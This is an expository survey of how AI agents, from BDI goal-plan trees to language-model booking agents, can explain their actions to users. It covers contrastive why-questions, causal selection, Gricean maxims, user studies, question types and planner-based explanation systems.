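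People tend to trace an event back to a deliberate act and stop there, even if a physical cause came later. If someone sets fire to dry grass and the wind carries the flames to a house, most people will name the arsonist as the cause, not the wind. This habit could distort explanations of an agent's actions, because "the user told it to change the flight" identifies a deliberate act but may hide a design fault.

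A third criterion is responsibility, or how much the outcome depended on a particular cause. Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern defined its degree as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before changing that cause would change the outcome. Suppose an agent cancels a ticket only if at least two of three checking programs approve. If exactly two approve, each of those two has a responsibility of 1, because either could have prevented the cancellation by rejecting it. If all three approve, each has a responsibility of 1/2, because one of the others would have to reject the cancellation before its own rejection could prevent it.

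These criteria can favour different causes of the same event. If one person attributes the crash to the bald tyre and another to the drunk driver, Lewis thinks they agree about the causal history and disagree only about which part matters for their inquiry. One may want to know what is easiest to fix, and the other who is to blame.

### What an answer may leave out

The psychologist Denis Hilton treated explanation as a form of conversation. In his model, an explainer first works out what caused the event and then uses some of that information to resolve the other person's puzzlement. The second task is subject to the ordinary rules of conversation, so a correct cause can still make a bad answer. Hilton took those rules from the philosopher Paul Grice, who grouped them under four maxims. Applied to the travel agent, they give some guidance on what to omit:

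- Quantity means giving as much information as the exchange needs and no more. The agent need not tell the traveller that she asked it to move the flight.
- Relation means being relevant. The agent can omit causes that would have been present in the foil as well.
- Manner means being clear, brief and orderly. Names of software tools and internal error codes can go if she would not understand them.
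- Quality means not saying what you believe to be false or lack evidence for. If nothing in the record supports a reason, the agent should not offer it.

Lewis lists similar faults without using Grice's terms. An explanation may tell the recipient what they already know, address the wrong questions, contain more than they can handle, or be true only by luck. He thinks these faults aren't specific to explanation, since they could also spoil a description of Melbourne's tram network.

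An answer can also omit what the listener will work out. Harding and colleagues show how this happens with a mathematical model of conversation. Bob asks his friend Alice why she is tanned, and she replies that she was just in Rome. In the model, A means that she was in Rome, B that it was sunny there, and C that something else tanned her, such as a tanning salon. She is tanned if (A and B) or C. Five of the eight combinations of A, B and C produce a tan, and Bob does not know which one is true.

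In the simplest version of the model, Bob takes the answer literally and updates his beliefs by the rule

P(situation | answer) ∝ Prior(situation) × 1 if the answer is true in that situation, or 0 if it is false.

"Because I was in Rome" is true only if being in Rome caused the tan, which requires sun. Two of the five situations remain, one with the salon and one without. It was sunny in three of the original five and in both that remain, so if Bob considered all five equally likely, his confidence that it was sunny rises from 60% to 100%, though Alice never mentioned the weather. If he already knew that it had rained in Rome all week, no situation would remain and he would still be puzzled.

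Such inferences make short answers efficient, but they can mislead. If the agent tells the traveller only that the airline forbids two bookings, she will probably conclude that the agent knew the rule and acted on it. She may also assume that nothing else important went wrong, because a cooperative speaker would have mentioned it. If the agent never looked up the rule, its answer misleads her in the same way as the remark that the hotel was near the station.

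### Contrastive and "what if" questions

A contrastive question is easy to confuse with a counterfactual one, which asks what would have happened if something had been different. When the traveller asks "Why did you cancel first rather than look for a seat?", she names an alternative action and wants to know what ruled it out. Her question would be counterfactual if she changed the circumstances and asked what the agent would have done, as in "What would you have done if the airline allowed two bookings?" Miller groups "what if" questions with "how" questions, which people answer by simulating a change to the situation. He considers why-questions harder, because people have to mentally undo what happened and simulate other causes.

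According to Lipton, we can often say with confidence what would have followed from an earlier change. If nobody had struck the match, it would not have lit. It is much harder to say what would have been different earlier if the match had not lit, since it might have been damp or nobody might have struck it. A why-question raises this harder problem, and its foil makes it manageable.

The two kinds of question are still closely connected. James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock, whose view Harding and colleagues build on, argue that an explanation should enable people to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. If the airline's rule explains why the agent cancelled first, removing the rule should change what the agent does. But many true answers to "what if" questions explain nothing the traveller wants to know. For example, the agent would not have cancelled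 the ticket if the airline's website had been down, but that doesn't tell the traveller why it didn't look for a seat first.

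## The reasons an explanation should cite

To find the causes that separate an action from its foil, a program needs a definition of what counts as a reason and where to find it. The most exact definition is for BDI agents. In *Why Bad Coffee?*, Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues describe a procedure, first published in 2021, that answers "Why did you do X?" with reasons from the agent's goals, beliefs and preferences. In 2026 Winikoff extended it to "Why did you do X instead of F?", where F is the foil.

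### The coffee tree

Both versions use the agent's goal-plan tree, in which every node is an action or a goal. An action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can carry it out, and postconditions, which hold afterwards. A goal has children, and the agent must either do all of them or choose one. When it must choose, each option can have a condition that determines when it is available.

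Here is the full tree for the coffee-fetching agent, which stands for an academic visiting another university:

- Get coffee, by choosing one of:
  - Kitchen coffee, if a staff card is available. Get a card (either your own, if you have one, or a colleague's, if a colleague is available), go to the kitchen, and get the coffee.
  - Office coffee, if Ann is in. Go to her office, get a pod, and make the coffee.
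  - Shop coffee, if you have money. Go to the shop, pay, and get the coffee.

Suppose again that the agent fetched its own card and got coffee from the kitchen. A colleague's card was also available and the agent had money, but Ann was out. Someone asks, "Why did you get your own card?"

### Six reasons for fetching a card

Winikoff's program explains an agent's action by citing three kinds of factor. A desire is a goal the agent was pursuing. A belief is a condition the agent believed to be true or false when it acted. A valuing is a preference for one option over another, which Winikoff and his colleagues took from Malle's account of how people explain actions. Each factor has a time tag because conditions may change after the agent acts. If someone asks about an action the agent never took, the program replies that the agent didn't take it.

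Five rules determine which factors go into the full answer:

- Ancestor goals: include the goals above the action in the tree, except those that only offer a choice. "I wanted kitchen coffee" already implies "I wanted coffee", so the program leaves out the vaguer goal.
- Preconditions: include whatever had to be true for this action and for the actions before it, unless an earlier step of the plan made it true. An agent that walked to the shop need not cite being there as a reason for buying coffee.
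- Conditions on the chosen branch: include the conditions that made the agent's chosen options available.
- Closed options: include the failed conditions that ruled out the alternatives.
- Open but less preferred options: if an alternative was available and the agent passed it over, include a preference for the option it chose.

The last two rules apply in full only when the agent can choose freely among the open options. Some agents go down a fixed list and take the first option whose condition holds. The program then cites failed conditions only for options higher on the list, and cites no preferences. If the options are mutually exclusive, it cites neither failed conditions nor preferences, because the condition on the chosen option already rules out the others.

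The rules produce six factors for the card. The last column of the table shows what happens to each if the person asks, "Why did you get your own card instead of a colleague's?"

| Factor | Rule that includes it | With a colleague's card as the foil |
|---|---|---|
| Desire: get kitchen coffee | Ancestor goal | Removed, because both cards serve this goal |
| Belief: I have my own card | Precondition, and condition on the chosen branch | Kept |
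| Belief: a staff card is available | Condition on the chosen branch | Removed, because this condition applies to both cards |
| Belief: Ann is out | Closed option | Removed, because it concerns where to get coffee |
| Valuing: my own card over a colleague's | Open but less preferred option | Kept |
| Valuing: kitchen coffee over shop coffee | Open but less preferred option | Removed, because it concerns where to get coffee |

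Winikoff uses the foil to filter the full answer. Getting one's own card and borrowing a colleague's card have many ancestor nodes in common. The ancestor-goal rule skips any goal above both actions, so the answer leaves out the desire for kitchen coffee. The branch-condition rule skips conditions on those shared goals, so the answer also leaves out the availability of a staff card.

The two rules about alternatives differ slightly because they must keep the choice where the two paths separated. They therefore ignore every shared node except the closest one, which here is the goal of getting a card. Ann's absence and the preference for the kitchen over the shop are both left out because they belong to the choice of coffee, higher up. The agent's explanation is then something like "I had my own card, and I'd rather use it than borrow one."

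The precondition rule is also narrower in a contrastive answer, where it covers only the action in the question and not earlier ones. This doesn't matter for the card, which was the agent's first action. Winikoff justifies the narrower rule with Grice's maxims. Someone who asks why the agent did X rather than F implies that X was the first action that surprised them, so they presumably accept the earlier ones.

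This filter is looser than Lipton's Difference Condition. Suppose the person asks, "Why did you get your own card instead of going to the shop?" The two paths now separate at the top of the tree, and the rules again give all six factors. These include Ann's absence, which would also have been part of the history if the agent had gone to the shop. They also include the agent's preference for its own card over a colleague's, which has nothing to do with the shop. The program selects factors by their position in the tree, without comparing each one with the foil.

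The valuings in the 2026 version have a different weakness, which is that the program infers them from the agent's choice. If the shop was open and the agent went to the kitchen, the program concludes that it preferred the kitchen. That adds little to the fact that the agent went there, and it would be false of an agent that picks at random among open options. The 2021 version can give more informative explanations because designers label each source of coffee with its quality, cost and distance. An agent can then explain that it accepted worse coffee, even though quality matters most to it, because the kitchen was cheaper and closer. Winikoff notes that designers could easily add these labels to the newer version.

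### Unstated foils and longer trees

If the asker doesn't state a foil, the program considers every valid one and combines the answers:

E(X/?) = the union of E(X/f) for every valid foil f

E(X/f) is the set of factors that explain why the agent did X instead of the foil f. A factor is left out only if it is absent from E(X/f) for every foil f.

A valid foil is an action the agent did not do but could have done instead of X. Checking this exactly would mean exploring other possible runs, so Winikoff uses a simpler test. X and the foil must lie under different options of the same choice, and each must be a possible first action of its option. If X is getting one's own card, the valid foils are borrowing a colleague's card, going to Ann's office and going to the shop. The shop foil alone requires the agent to cite all six factors, so its answer is no shorter than if it had ignored foils.

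Under this definition, an action with no valid foils also gets an empty answer, because there are no answers to combine. Going to the kitchen is one such action, since it is the second step of its branch. Someone who wonders why the agent went to the kitchen and not the shop would have to ask about the card, where the two paths separated. An ordinary asker can't be expected to know this, so a usable system would need to trace the question back to that choice or give the full answer.

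Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees to measure how much a stated foil shortens answers. Each had at least 20 nodes, up to five levels, and two to five children per goal, values based on an existing tree for an agent that makes pancakes. For each action with valid foils, the program compared the full answer with the contrastive answer for each foil. The median contrastive answer stopped growing once the full answer exceeded about ten factors, so the saving increased with the size of the full answer. Contrastive answers were also much shorter than full answers on two trees from a programming competition, one for controlling an elevator and one for logistics.

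A filter can't make an answer longer, so the useful result is that the saving grows, which suggests that contrastive answers would stay manageable for agents with much larger plans. But the conditions in random trees have no meaning, so this test cannot show whether the remaining factors are the ones people want. The foil was also always explicit, and the coffee example shows how much of the saving can disappear when the foil is implicit.

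### Goals, beliefs or preferences

Earlier researchers had asked people which reasons they found useful. Maaike Harbers and her colleagues built characters for training games, such as a firefighter whose behaviour a trainee has to understand. *Guidelines for Developing Explainable Cognitive Models*, by Harbers, Broekens and colleagues, compares three small studies of explanations from such characters. In two studies, people chose the most useful of four explanations for each action, each giving a single reason. The choices included the goal the action directly served, the goal above that one, and the belief that allowed the agent to choose the action.

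In the first study, eight navy instructors played through a fire on board a ship and then explained 12 actions. In the second, 20 people with no firefighting experience considered 16 actions by a lead firefighter at a house fire. The table gives the percentage of choices for each kind of reason. Some rows do not add up to 100 because of rounding and because the table omits a fourth option, which differed between the studies and never received more than 10%.

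| People and type of action | Goal directly above | Goal one level higher | Belief directly above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructors, steps in any order | 33 | 50 | 13 |
| Instructors, steps in fixed order | 51 | 21 | 28 |
| Novices, steps in any order | 25 | 16 | 50 |
| Novices, steps in fixed order | 43 | 14 | 34 |
| Novices, one of several options | 8 | 8 | 85 |
| Novices, step done only under some condition | 2 | 2 | 97 |

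Instructors mostly chose goals as explanations, and novices mostly chose beliefs. Harbers and colleagues suggest that people who know a task care more about the bigger picture, while newcomers learn things from beliefs that they could not have guessed. But part of the difference arises because only the novices judged actions that depended on a choice or a condition. A belief is the obvious answer for those actions because it explains why the agent took that option. For steps in a fixed order, which both groups judged, instructors chose beliefs 28% of the time and novices 34%.

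In the third study, 30 people who knew how to make pancakes rated explanations of a virtual cook's actions from 1 to 5. Each person saw only one kind of explanation. Explanations that cited the goal directly above the action (the parent goal) averaged between 2.9 and 3.2, depending on the type of action, and those that cited the belief averaged between 2.4 and 2.8. *User Evaluated Explainable BDI Agents* (Broekens, Harbers and colleagues) presents the same experiment and concludes that the parent goal is the most important default, but that every action seemed to need at least one other element.

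People's own explanations were short too. Of the 88 that the instructors wrote, 62 contained one belief or goal and 26 contained two. The pancake makers selected an average of 1.7 elements from the cook's tree. Harbers and colleagues therefore recommend giving the goal and the belief directly above an action in the tree. They make an exception when the action is one of several options, because its parent goal can be uninformative. For example, "I cycled to the shop because I wanted to go to the shop" doesn't help, so the agent should cite the next goal up, buying ingredients.

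None of these studies offered people a preference as a reason. Winikoff and colleagues did so in a survey of 109 people, who each saw the coffee agent do one of three things and ranked five explanations of it. One explanation followed Harbers's pattern, for example that the agent wanted coffee and Ann was in her room. People ranked it below both a specific comparison with the other sources of coffee and a combination of preferences and beliefs. In two of the three groups, the combination also ranked higher than the comparison alone.

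The scenario may have favoured preferences. Everyone knew that the agent wanted coffee, so citing this goal only repeated what they had already been told. But a second survey, about a software personal assistant, gave a similar result. People preferred explanations that combined preferences, beliefs and desires, and including a preference was most strongly associated with a high ranking. They did not favour explanations with forward-looking links, such as "I went to the kitchen in order to get coffee later." Winikoff and Sidorenko, in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, also found evidence that explanations with only one factor are too short.

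The studies support citing two or three factors. If the agent had several open options, one factor should be a preference, provided the agent really ranked the options. If a condition ruled out the alternatives, citing that condition is better than citing a preference. Citing the goal is useful when the asker might not know it. These findings come from small studies of what people like, using simple tasks, so they are only reasonable defaults.

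Any such recommendation also depends on how designers arrange the tree. Harbers and colleagues describe a character who goes to the head officer and reports new information. Designers could place these two steps side by side in the tree, or make going to the officer a step towards the goal of reporting. The character would behave the same either way, but citing the goal directly above an action would give a different explanation. So designers have to check a tree by reading the explanations it produces as well as by watching what the agent does.

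### What a whole task needs

Citing the factors behind a single action is not enough when the traveller returns to find that her agent has spent an hour rebooking her trip. She needs to know the current state of the booking before she can ask about any one step. Langley and colleagues had already called for agents to give summary reports and explain changes of plan as part of explainable agency. A summary might tell her that the old flight is cancelled, that no new seat is booked, and that the agent is still searching.

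A summary can be short if it focuses on what was unusual. In *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models*, Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues (2026) built a system that compares one run with earlier ones. A person and a robot inspected the cases of computer drives together, and the system recorded the number of tasks in each plan, how long the plan took, and how much human intervention it needed. For each property, the system finds the shortest range that covers a chosen share of past runs. It counts a run as typical only if all three properties fall within their ranges.

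Suppose ten earlier rebookings took 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 15 and 30 minutes, and the chosen share is 80%. The shortest range that covers eight of them is 4 to 8 minutes, so a rebooking that takes an hour is clearly atypical and worth mentioning. But a typical run can still be a bad one. If the agent always cancels before finding a seat, this method would never flag that.

The traveller also needs to know where the agent departed from its plan. Winikoff and colleagues' 2021 procedure covers the simplest case. Suppose the academic goes to Ann's office but finds that she has left for a meeting. He goes to the shop instead, and the explanation includes his failed attempt to get office coffee. The program finds this by moving up the tree from the failed action to the nearest choice, where the agent tried another option.

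An explanation of a departure from the plan should also give its cause, if the agent knows it. Sado and colleagues describe a system called ARTUE, which compares what happens with what its plan led it to expect. When the two differ, it looks for a hidden fact that would explain the difference, and it can then adopt a new goal. A good explanation for the traveller would have the same parts: the agent expected the seat search to return flights, it received an error, it concluded that the airline's site was down, and it turned to another airline. The agent should say that its conclusion about the site is a guess.

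Jang and Sundar (2026), in *Less Interaction But More Explanation*, propose three types of explanation for present agents, including systems in which several agents divide up the work:

- Action-process explanations cover what the system did, in what order and why. They include how it interpreted the user's goal, which tools it used, and which agent carried out each step.
- Uncertainty explanations cover what the system does not know, what it assumed, which sources it relied on, and where its result is most likely to be wrong.
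- Coordination explanations cover how the agents divided the task, whether they worked independently, and how they settled disagreements.

Coordination is not among Winikoff's factors, which describe a single agent. It matters because people tend to trust a conclusion more when several sources agree. If two agents confirm that a flight has seats but both read the same outdated page, their agreement adds no evidence, and the user should know that. Uncertainty is also missing from the coffee tree, where the agent either believes that Ann is out or does not. An agent that failed to find her should give a more cautious explanation than one that saw her leave.

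Jang and Sundar recommend giving some of this information before the agent acts. A user who sees the planned steps can correct a misunderstanding while it is still easy to fix. Uncertainty, however, often emerges only during the task or afterwards. They also warn against giving everything at once. They think ChatGPT's agent mode displayed too many steps for users to review, which could discourage people from checking at all. They suggest letting users choose which types of explanation they see and when. Their position paper has no user study of its own, so it offers good reasons for the three types but no evidence that they help.

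None of the three types requires an agent to report how its actions affected other people. Goal-plan trees don't require this either. In the coffee tree, the only postcondition of borrowing a colleague's card is that the agent has a card. The tree doesn't record that the colleague now has none, so an explanation drawn from it can't include that fact. Designers write postconditions to help the agent plan, so they include an effect on someone else only if a later step depends on it or they deliberately choose to record it.

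An account of a task should also include what people can still undo. Suppose an agent cancels a plane ticket that the airline will restore within 24 hours. This option may be the most urgent thing for the traveller to learn about, even though it played no part in why the agent cancelled the ticket and so isn't a reason in any of the senses that philosophers distinguish. Designers could record for each tool whether its effects are reversible, who can reverse them and until when, and the agent could list this next to the actions it took.

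### When there is no tree

A language-model agent usually has no goal-plan tree, and without one an explainer can't recover all the factors. The agent's main goal is in the user's request. The execution trace usually includes failed attempts, and its tool results show what information the agent received, though not whether the agent relied on it. An explainer can also infer some preconditions from the tools: for example, an agent can't pay for a seat without a payment method.

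The factors that concern alternatives are much harder to recover. An explainer needs a list of options to say that one was unavailable, or available but less preferred. The coffee agent has a written list of three ways to get coffee. A language model could have produced almost any command at that point, and the trace seldom shows which ones it considered. It may not have ranked any of them. In the surveys, people particularly liked explanations with preferences, so it is very tempting to supply preferences that the record doesn't contain.

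To answer a contrastive question, Winikoff's program decides what to leave out by finding the goals that the action and the foil share. Without a tree, the explainer cannot find shared goals this way, or list the valid foils when the asker does not name one. The explainer has to judge which causes would also have led to the foil, or test this by changing the agent's input and running the agent again.

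Some researchers try to rebuild the missing structure. *Ex-Plan*, by Davies and Esfandiari, reconstructs the context of a decision from an execution trace and the agent's plans, including the event that triggers each plan and the condition that allows it. This removes the need for a separate tree, but it relies on explicit plans, so it works only for agents written in AgentSpeak, a BDI programming language. For other kinds of agent, Winikoff suggests modelling their observed behaviour as a graph and using it to attribute beliefs and intentions to them. Other researchers have already used such graphs to answer plain why-questions. But the graphs describe what an agent tends to do, so explanations based on them may miss what happened in an unusual run.

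Another approach is to take an explanation's content from a store of explicit facts about past runs, and use a language model only to make it shorter and easier to read. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues built their system this way. They point out that language models often lack access to a robot's internal states and can produce fluent text with no basis in them. The traveller's agent could use this approach to the extent that its software logs what it did, but the approach can't supply reasons that nobody recorded.

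Designers could also add a small tree of options for the actions that matter most. Before an agent cancels a ticket, for example, its software could require it to list the options, check the conditions on each and rank those that remain. The software would then carry out the highest-ranked option. An explanation could cite the ranking and the options ruled out, because they would have determined the action, though they wouldn't explain why the model ranked the options as it did. If the model could write the list and then do something else, the list would be just another self-report.

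## From a question to an answer

A log can contain the right reasons and still be useless to the traveller until a program connects it with the sentence she typed. "Why did you cancel my ticket before you had a new one?" contains no step number and no tool name. Software that answers it has to go through several stages:

1. Recognise that she wants an explanation, and not a status report or a change of plan.
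2. Classify the question. Hers is a why-question that states its foil.
3. Identify the action and the foil, which here are today's cancellation and finding a seat first.
4. Retrieve the answer from stored records, or compute it by running the agent or a planner again.
5. Phrase the answer in words she understands.
6. Handle whatever she asks next, such as "Can you get the old one back?"

Mistakes in the early stages carry through to the end. If the software drops the second half of her question, it may correctly find that she had asked for a different flight and say so clearly, but leave the second half unanswered.

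### Recognising a request

A user who asks "What is the status of my booking?" wants a fact that the agent can read from the current state of the task. If the user asks "Why is my booking still pending?", the agent has to give a cause, and repeating that the booking is pending does not answer the question. But the wording does not reliably show which kind of answer the user wants. "What happened to my seat?" is often a request for an explanation, although it contains no "why".

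Some why-questions are mainly complaints or instructions. Suppose the traveller told the agent to email her new itinerary to her employer, and an hour later she asks, "Why haven't you sent it?" She may want the reason, or she may be complaining or telling the agent to send it now. If she wanted it sent, a list of reasons will annoy her. But if the agent treats her question as an order, it may send an itinerary that it was holding back because the airline had not confirmed the seat, and it can't take the email back.

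The reply "The airline hasn't confirmed your seat yet. Shall I send it anyway?" works for all three readings, because it gives the reason and leaves the decision to her. The execution trace can help the agent choose a reply, because it shows whether she had already authorised the email and whether anything still prevents the agent from sending it. If she had authorised it and nothing prevents it, the agent can send the email and then explain the delay.

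An agent can also detect that an explanation is needed before anyone asks. In *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving*, Braoui, Bouali and Farhi (2026) built a simulated taxi whose passengers can ask it to drive faster, drive more carefully or stop. One language model interprets the request. Another compares it with what the car is doing and triggers an explanation if the two clearly conflict for a safety reason. A third writes the explanation. The passenger's request is the foil, since someone who asked the car to go faster will wonder why it is slowing down.

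Braoui and colleagues judged these explanations only by examining examples. They found the explanations useful when the car delayed or overrode a request, but of little value for small changes of speed. In one example, the taxi tells the passenger that it is accelerating to merge with traffic, though the simulated road had one lane in each direction and the car could not change lanes. The model had chosen that reason from a summary of the surroundings, without access to the workings of the neural network that drove the car.

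### Kinds of question and the data they need

Much of the work on question types began with context-aware applications, which respond to things such as a person's location or activity. In 2009, Lim, Dey and Avrahami showed people examples of such a system's behaviour with different explanations and tested how well they understood it. Explanations of why the system had acted as it did improved understanding. Explanations of why it had not acted differently led to lower understanding, though people still performed adequately. This is only weak evidence against contrastive answers, because the researchers chose which explanations to show, whether or not anyone had that alternative in mind.

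Lim and Dey later built a toolkit that answers eight types of question: what, why, why not, what if, how to, what the inputs are, what the outputs are, and how certain the system is. In 2020, Liao, Gruen and Miller published a larger question bank, drawing on interviews with designers of AI products. It divides "how" questions into three kinds: how the system works overall, what would have to change to get a different output, and what could change without affecting the output. It also includes questions about the system's training data and performance.

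People can also ask an agent that acts over time what it will do next. The table applies the main types of question to the booking agent.

| Type | Example | What the program needs |
|---|---|---|
| What | What have you done with my booking? | The execution trace and the booking's current state |
| Why | Why did you cancel the ticket? | The goals, beliefs and conditions that led to that step |
| Why not | Why didn't you find a seat first? | The same, plus whatever ruled out the alternative |
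| What if | What would you do if the fare doubled? | A way to rerun or simulate the agent with a changed input |
| How | How can I keep the old ticket? | A search for changes that would produce that result |
| What next | What will you do now? | A stored plan, or a prediction if there is none |
| How sure | How sure are you that there is a seat? | The evidence and an estimate of its reliability |

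An ordinary log is enough to answer most "what" questions, but designers have to prepare for other types. They cannot rely on a question's opening word to identify its type. "How did you find this fare?" is about the past and can be answered from the trace alone, whereas "How can I get a cheaper one?" requires a new search.

### Questions after a mission

The military simulation agents that Langley and colleagues singled out avoided most of the difficulty of interpreting questions. Van Lent and colleagues (2004) built theirs for Full Spectrum Command, a US Army training game in which a trainee commands an infantry company. In the review after a mission, the trainee chose a moment, a simulated soldier and a question from a list. These choices determined the type of question and the action it concerned. But users of such a menu can ask only the questions its designers foresaw.

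Johnson's Debrief (1994) explained the decisions of a simulated fighter pilot by recalling the situation in which the pilot made a decision, changing one feature of it, and letting the pilot decide again. For example, if the pilot had turned because of a radar contact, it would no longer turn when the contact was removed. Debrief could therefore identify which factors had led to a decision and what the pilot would have done in a slightly different situation. It also learned to recognise similar situations in which the same reasons would apply, so it did not have to repeat the experiments.

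This method tests a cause directly, so it does not need a designer to have written the reason down. But changing one feature at a time misses causes when either would be enough without the other. If two radar contacts could each have made the pilot turn, both would seem irrelevant unless the program removed them together.

### Describing when an agent acts

Debrief explained one decision at a time. Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, built a system that describes a robot's policy, the rule that determines which action the robot takes in each state. The system answers questions that fit a few templates, including "When do you do X?", "Why didn't you do X?" and "What do you do when Y?" It works for hand-written policies and for learned ones, including those stored in neural networks.

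The system first records the states the robot's program passes through as it runs and the action it takes in each. Designers supply a vocabulary of yes-or-no statements about those states. To answer "When do you do X?", the system collects every state in which the robot does X and looks for the shortest logical description that covers those states and no others.

Suppose a simple booking agent's states can be described with three statements, which gives eight possible combinations. The agent cancels the old ticket in only three of them:

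| Traveller has confirmed the change | New seat found | Airline forbids two bookings |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No |
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes |

If the traveller has confirmed the change and the agent has found a new seat, the agent cancels whatever the airline's rule is, so the program can leave the rule out of that case. If she has confirmed and the airline forbids two bookings, the agent cancels whether or not it has found a new seat, so the program can leave the seat out. Combining the two cases gives the answer: "I cancel when you have confirmed the change and either I have found a new seat or the airline forbids two bookings."

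To answer "Why didn't you cancel?", the program compares the state in question with similar states in which the agent does cancel. Suppose the traveller had confirmed, but there was no new seat and the airline allowed two bookings. Changing either of the last two facts would have made the agent cancel, so the answer is "I hadn't found a new seat, and this airline allows two bookings." To answer "What do you do when the traveller hasn't confirmed?", the program finds the states that match that description and lists the agent's actions in them.

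Hayes and Shah wanted such descriptions to help non-experts find faults. In this example, someone could spot that the agent will cancel a ticket without having a replacement at any airline that forbids two bookings, which would be nearly impossible to see by inspecting a neural network.

The method's design limits it in three ways. The number of combinations doubles with each new statement, so twenty statements produce more than a million, and the program will never observe most of them. The vocabulary can also omit something the agent reacts to, such as the fare. Two states can then look identical but lead to different actions, and no description will separate them. Finally, if every airline that forbade two bookings in the observed runs was also a budget airline, the observations would not show which fact mattered.

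### Language models as translators

Templates require people to learn which questions the system accepts. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets people ask in their own words. Language models translate each question into a formal one, a conventional planner computes the answer, and language models put that answer into ordinary language.

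The system helps someone choose goals when there isn't time for all of them. In the researchers' small example, a parent wants to go shopping (S), cook dinner (C) and take the children to a match (M), but dinner and the match both fall in the evening. The planner finds the conflicts, which are sets of goals that no plan can achieve together, though dropping any one goal from the set makes the others achievable. The only conflict here is {C, M}. The planner also finds the corrections, which are minimal sets of goals whose removal makes all the remaining goals achievable together. Here, they are {C} and {M}.

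Suppose the current plan includes shopping and the match, and the parent asks, "Why can't I cook dinner?" A language model translates this into a question type, why-not, and a goal, C. The planner's answer is

E = the smallest sets of the form K \ {C}, where K is a conflict and K ⊆ {S, M} ∪ {C}

The planner takes each conflict that contains only dinner and goals the plan already achieves, and removes dinner from it. The conflict {C, M} becomes {M}, which a language model can phrase as "Dinner clashes with the match." For "What if I cook dinner?", the planner uses the same set, but the answer is that the parent would have to miss the match. For "How can I cook dinner?", it uses the corrections, and the answer is to drop the match.

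A language model also sorts incoming messages. It answers general questions itself, such as which questions the person may ask. It passes follow-up questions to the model that phrases explanations and sends everything else to the planner. If a question mentions a goal the system does not know, another model translates the goal into a logical formula. For example, "never bring kids shopping" becomes a rule that the children are not at the store at any step.

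Fouilhé and colleagues tested the system with 131 people, who had 15 minutes to choose among 19 family activities with 224 conflicts. Each activity was worth points, and the best possible plan scored 27. The 66 people who used the language models averaged 20.8 points, and the 65 who chose questions from a fixed list and received template answers averaged 20.5. The difference was not statistically significant, but the language-model group rated the explanations as more helpful.

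That group also asked half as many questions, 11.4 on average compared with 22.8, but the system turned them into 41.7 queries to the planner. A question such as "Can I add any other goals?" becomes a separate query for each goal. People in the language-model group who asked more questions tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.33), but there was no such link in the other group. The conversation may have helped, or keener participants may have asked more and planned better.

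The researchers checked 100 of the questions by hand and found that the system had identified both the type and the goals correctly in 91. Its accuracy may be lower on questions that people word themselves. People in a pilot study had struggled to think of questions, so the system offered suggestions, and 62% of the questions people asked came from these. A random sample therefore probably includes many questions written by a language model. But all the models were copies of GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from April 2025, and newer ones may do better.

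Most of the errors were in sorting the questions. Sometimes the system asked for clarification it did not need, which wasted a little time. At other times it treated a new question as a follow-up, so a language model answered without consulting the planner. This is worse because the answer may be invented, yet it looks just like one based on a calculation. The study did not test the translation of new goals, which was switched off so that everyone would face the same problem. It also did not measure whether the phrased answers matched the planner's results.

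### Dry runs

Someone may also ask why an agent won't do something it has never tried. The log has no entry for this, so the program has to find out what would happen. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) proposes a dry run of the agent's reasoning.

Their example is a rover that patrols a store of radioactive waste, measuring radiation at a series of waypoints while keeping a set distance from the steel drums. A BDI agent makes the rover's main decisions. All sensor information passes through the unit that contains both the agent and a separate program called the Explainer. If the rover turns away from waypoint B and goes to C because the agent believes there is an obstacle on the way to B, the Explainer can find that reason in stored information.

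A safety inspector might instead ask, "Why can't you go to waypoint X?", where X is too close to a drum. The Explainer finds the plan that matches the request and has the agent evaluate it. The plan breaks the distance rule, so the Explainer reports that rule and what the map shows. The inspector could test each safety rule this way before anyone connects the software to a real rover.

Luckcuck and colleagues describe a design but have not implemented it. They expect that an existing agent would have to be modified so that the Explainer could find the right plan and start the evaluation. The software would also have to keep a dry run from moving the wheels, since the test matters most when the agent wrongly accepts the instruction.

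A dry run covers only what the agent believes at that moment. If the map later shows a drum in the wrong place, the rover might still drive too close to it. The architecture therefore also allows for a model checker, a program that explores every way the agent's code could run and can prove that the agent's decisions always satisfy a stated rule. This proof covers far more cases than a dry run, but it cannot correct a false map either.

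Engineers could try something similar with the booking agent by copying its state, replacing its tools with simulated ones and giving it the instruction. They would have to repeat the test, because a language model may respond differently each time. If it refused every time, they could fairly report that "it refused in all 20 trials", but not that "it can't do that". They would also have to vary the instructions to find the reason, because no failed condition would explain the refusal.

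### When to ask what the person meant

Suppose the traveller asks, "Why did you book the 7 a.m. flight?" She may want to know why the agent did not choose a later flight, a different airline or a train, or why it booked anything without asking her. If the agent guesses that she meant a later flight, it may reply that later flights cost £200 more. If she was objecting to the lack of consultation, this does not answer her. She might even conclude that the agent was entitled to book without her approval, because it answered as if it were.

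A wrong guess about the type of question can do similar harm. In the system by Fouilhé and colleagues, "Can I cook dinner?" means "Can I cook dinner without giving up anything in the current plan?", and the answer is no. The answer to "How can I cook dinner?" is that dropping the match would make it possible. A parent who would happily skip the match but asks the first question might give up on dinner.

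One safeguard is to ask for confirmation every time. The taxi that Braoui and colleagues built restates each request and asks the passenger whether it has understood correctly before acting. It interpreted 32 of 33 test requests correctly, but mistook a request to stop for a request to drive more carefully. Confirmation lets the passenger correct such an error, but in an emergency it delays braking even when the taxi has understood "stop" correctly. It would be safer for the taxi to start braking before it asks.

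For explanations, asking every time is usually unnecessary. If every plausible foil leads to the same answer, the software can simply give it. Otherwise, the decision depends on how likely a wrong guess is and how much it would matter. Let p be the probability that the most likely reading is correct, w the cost of answering the wrong question, and q the cost of asking. Asking is worthwhile if

(1 − p) × w > q

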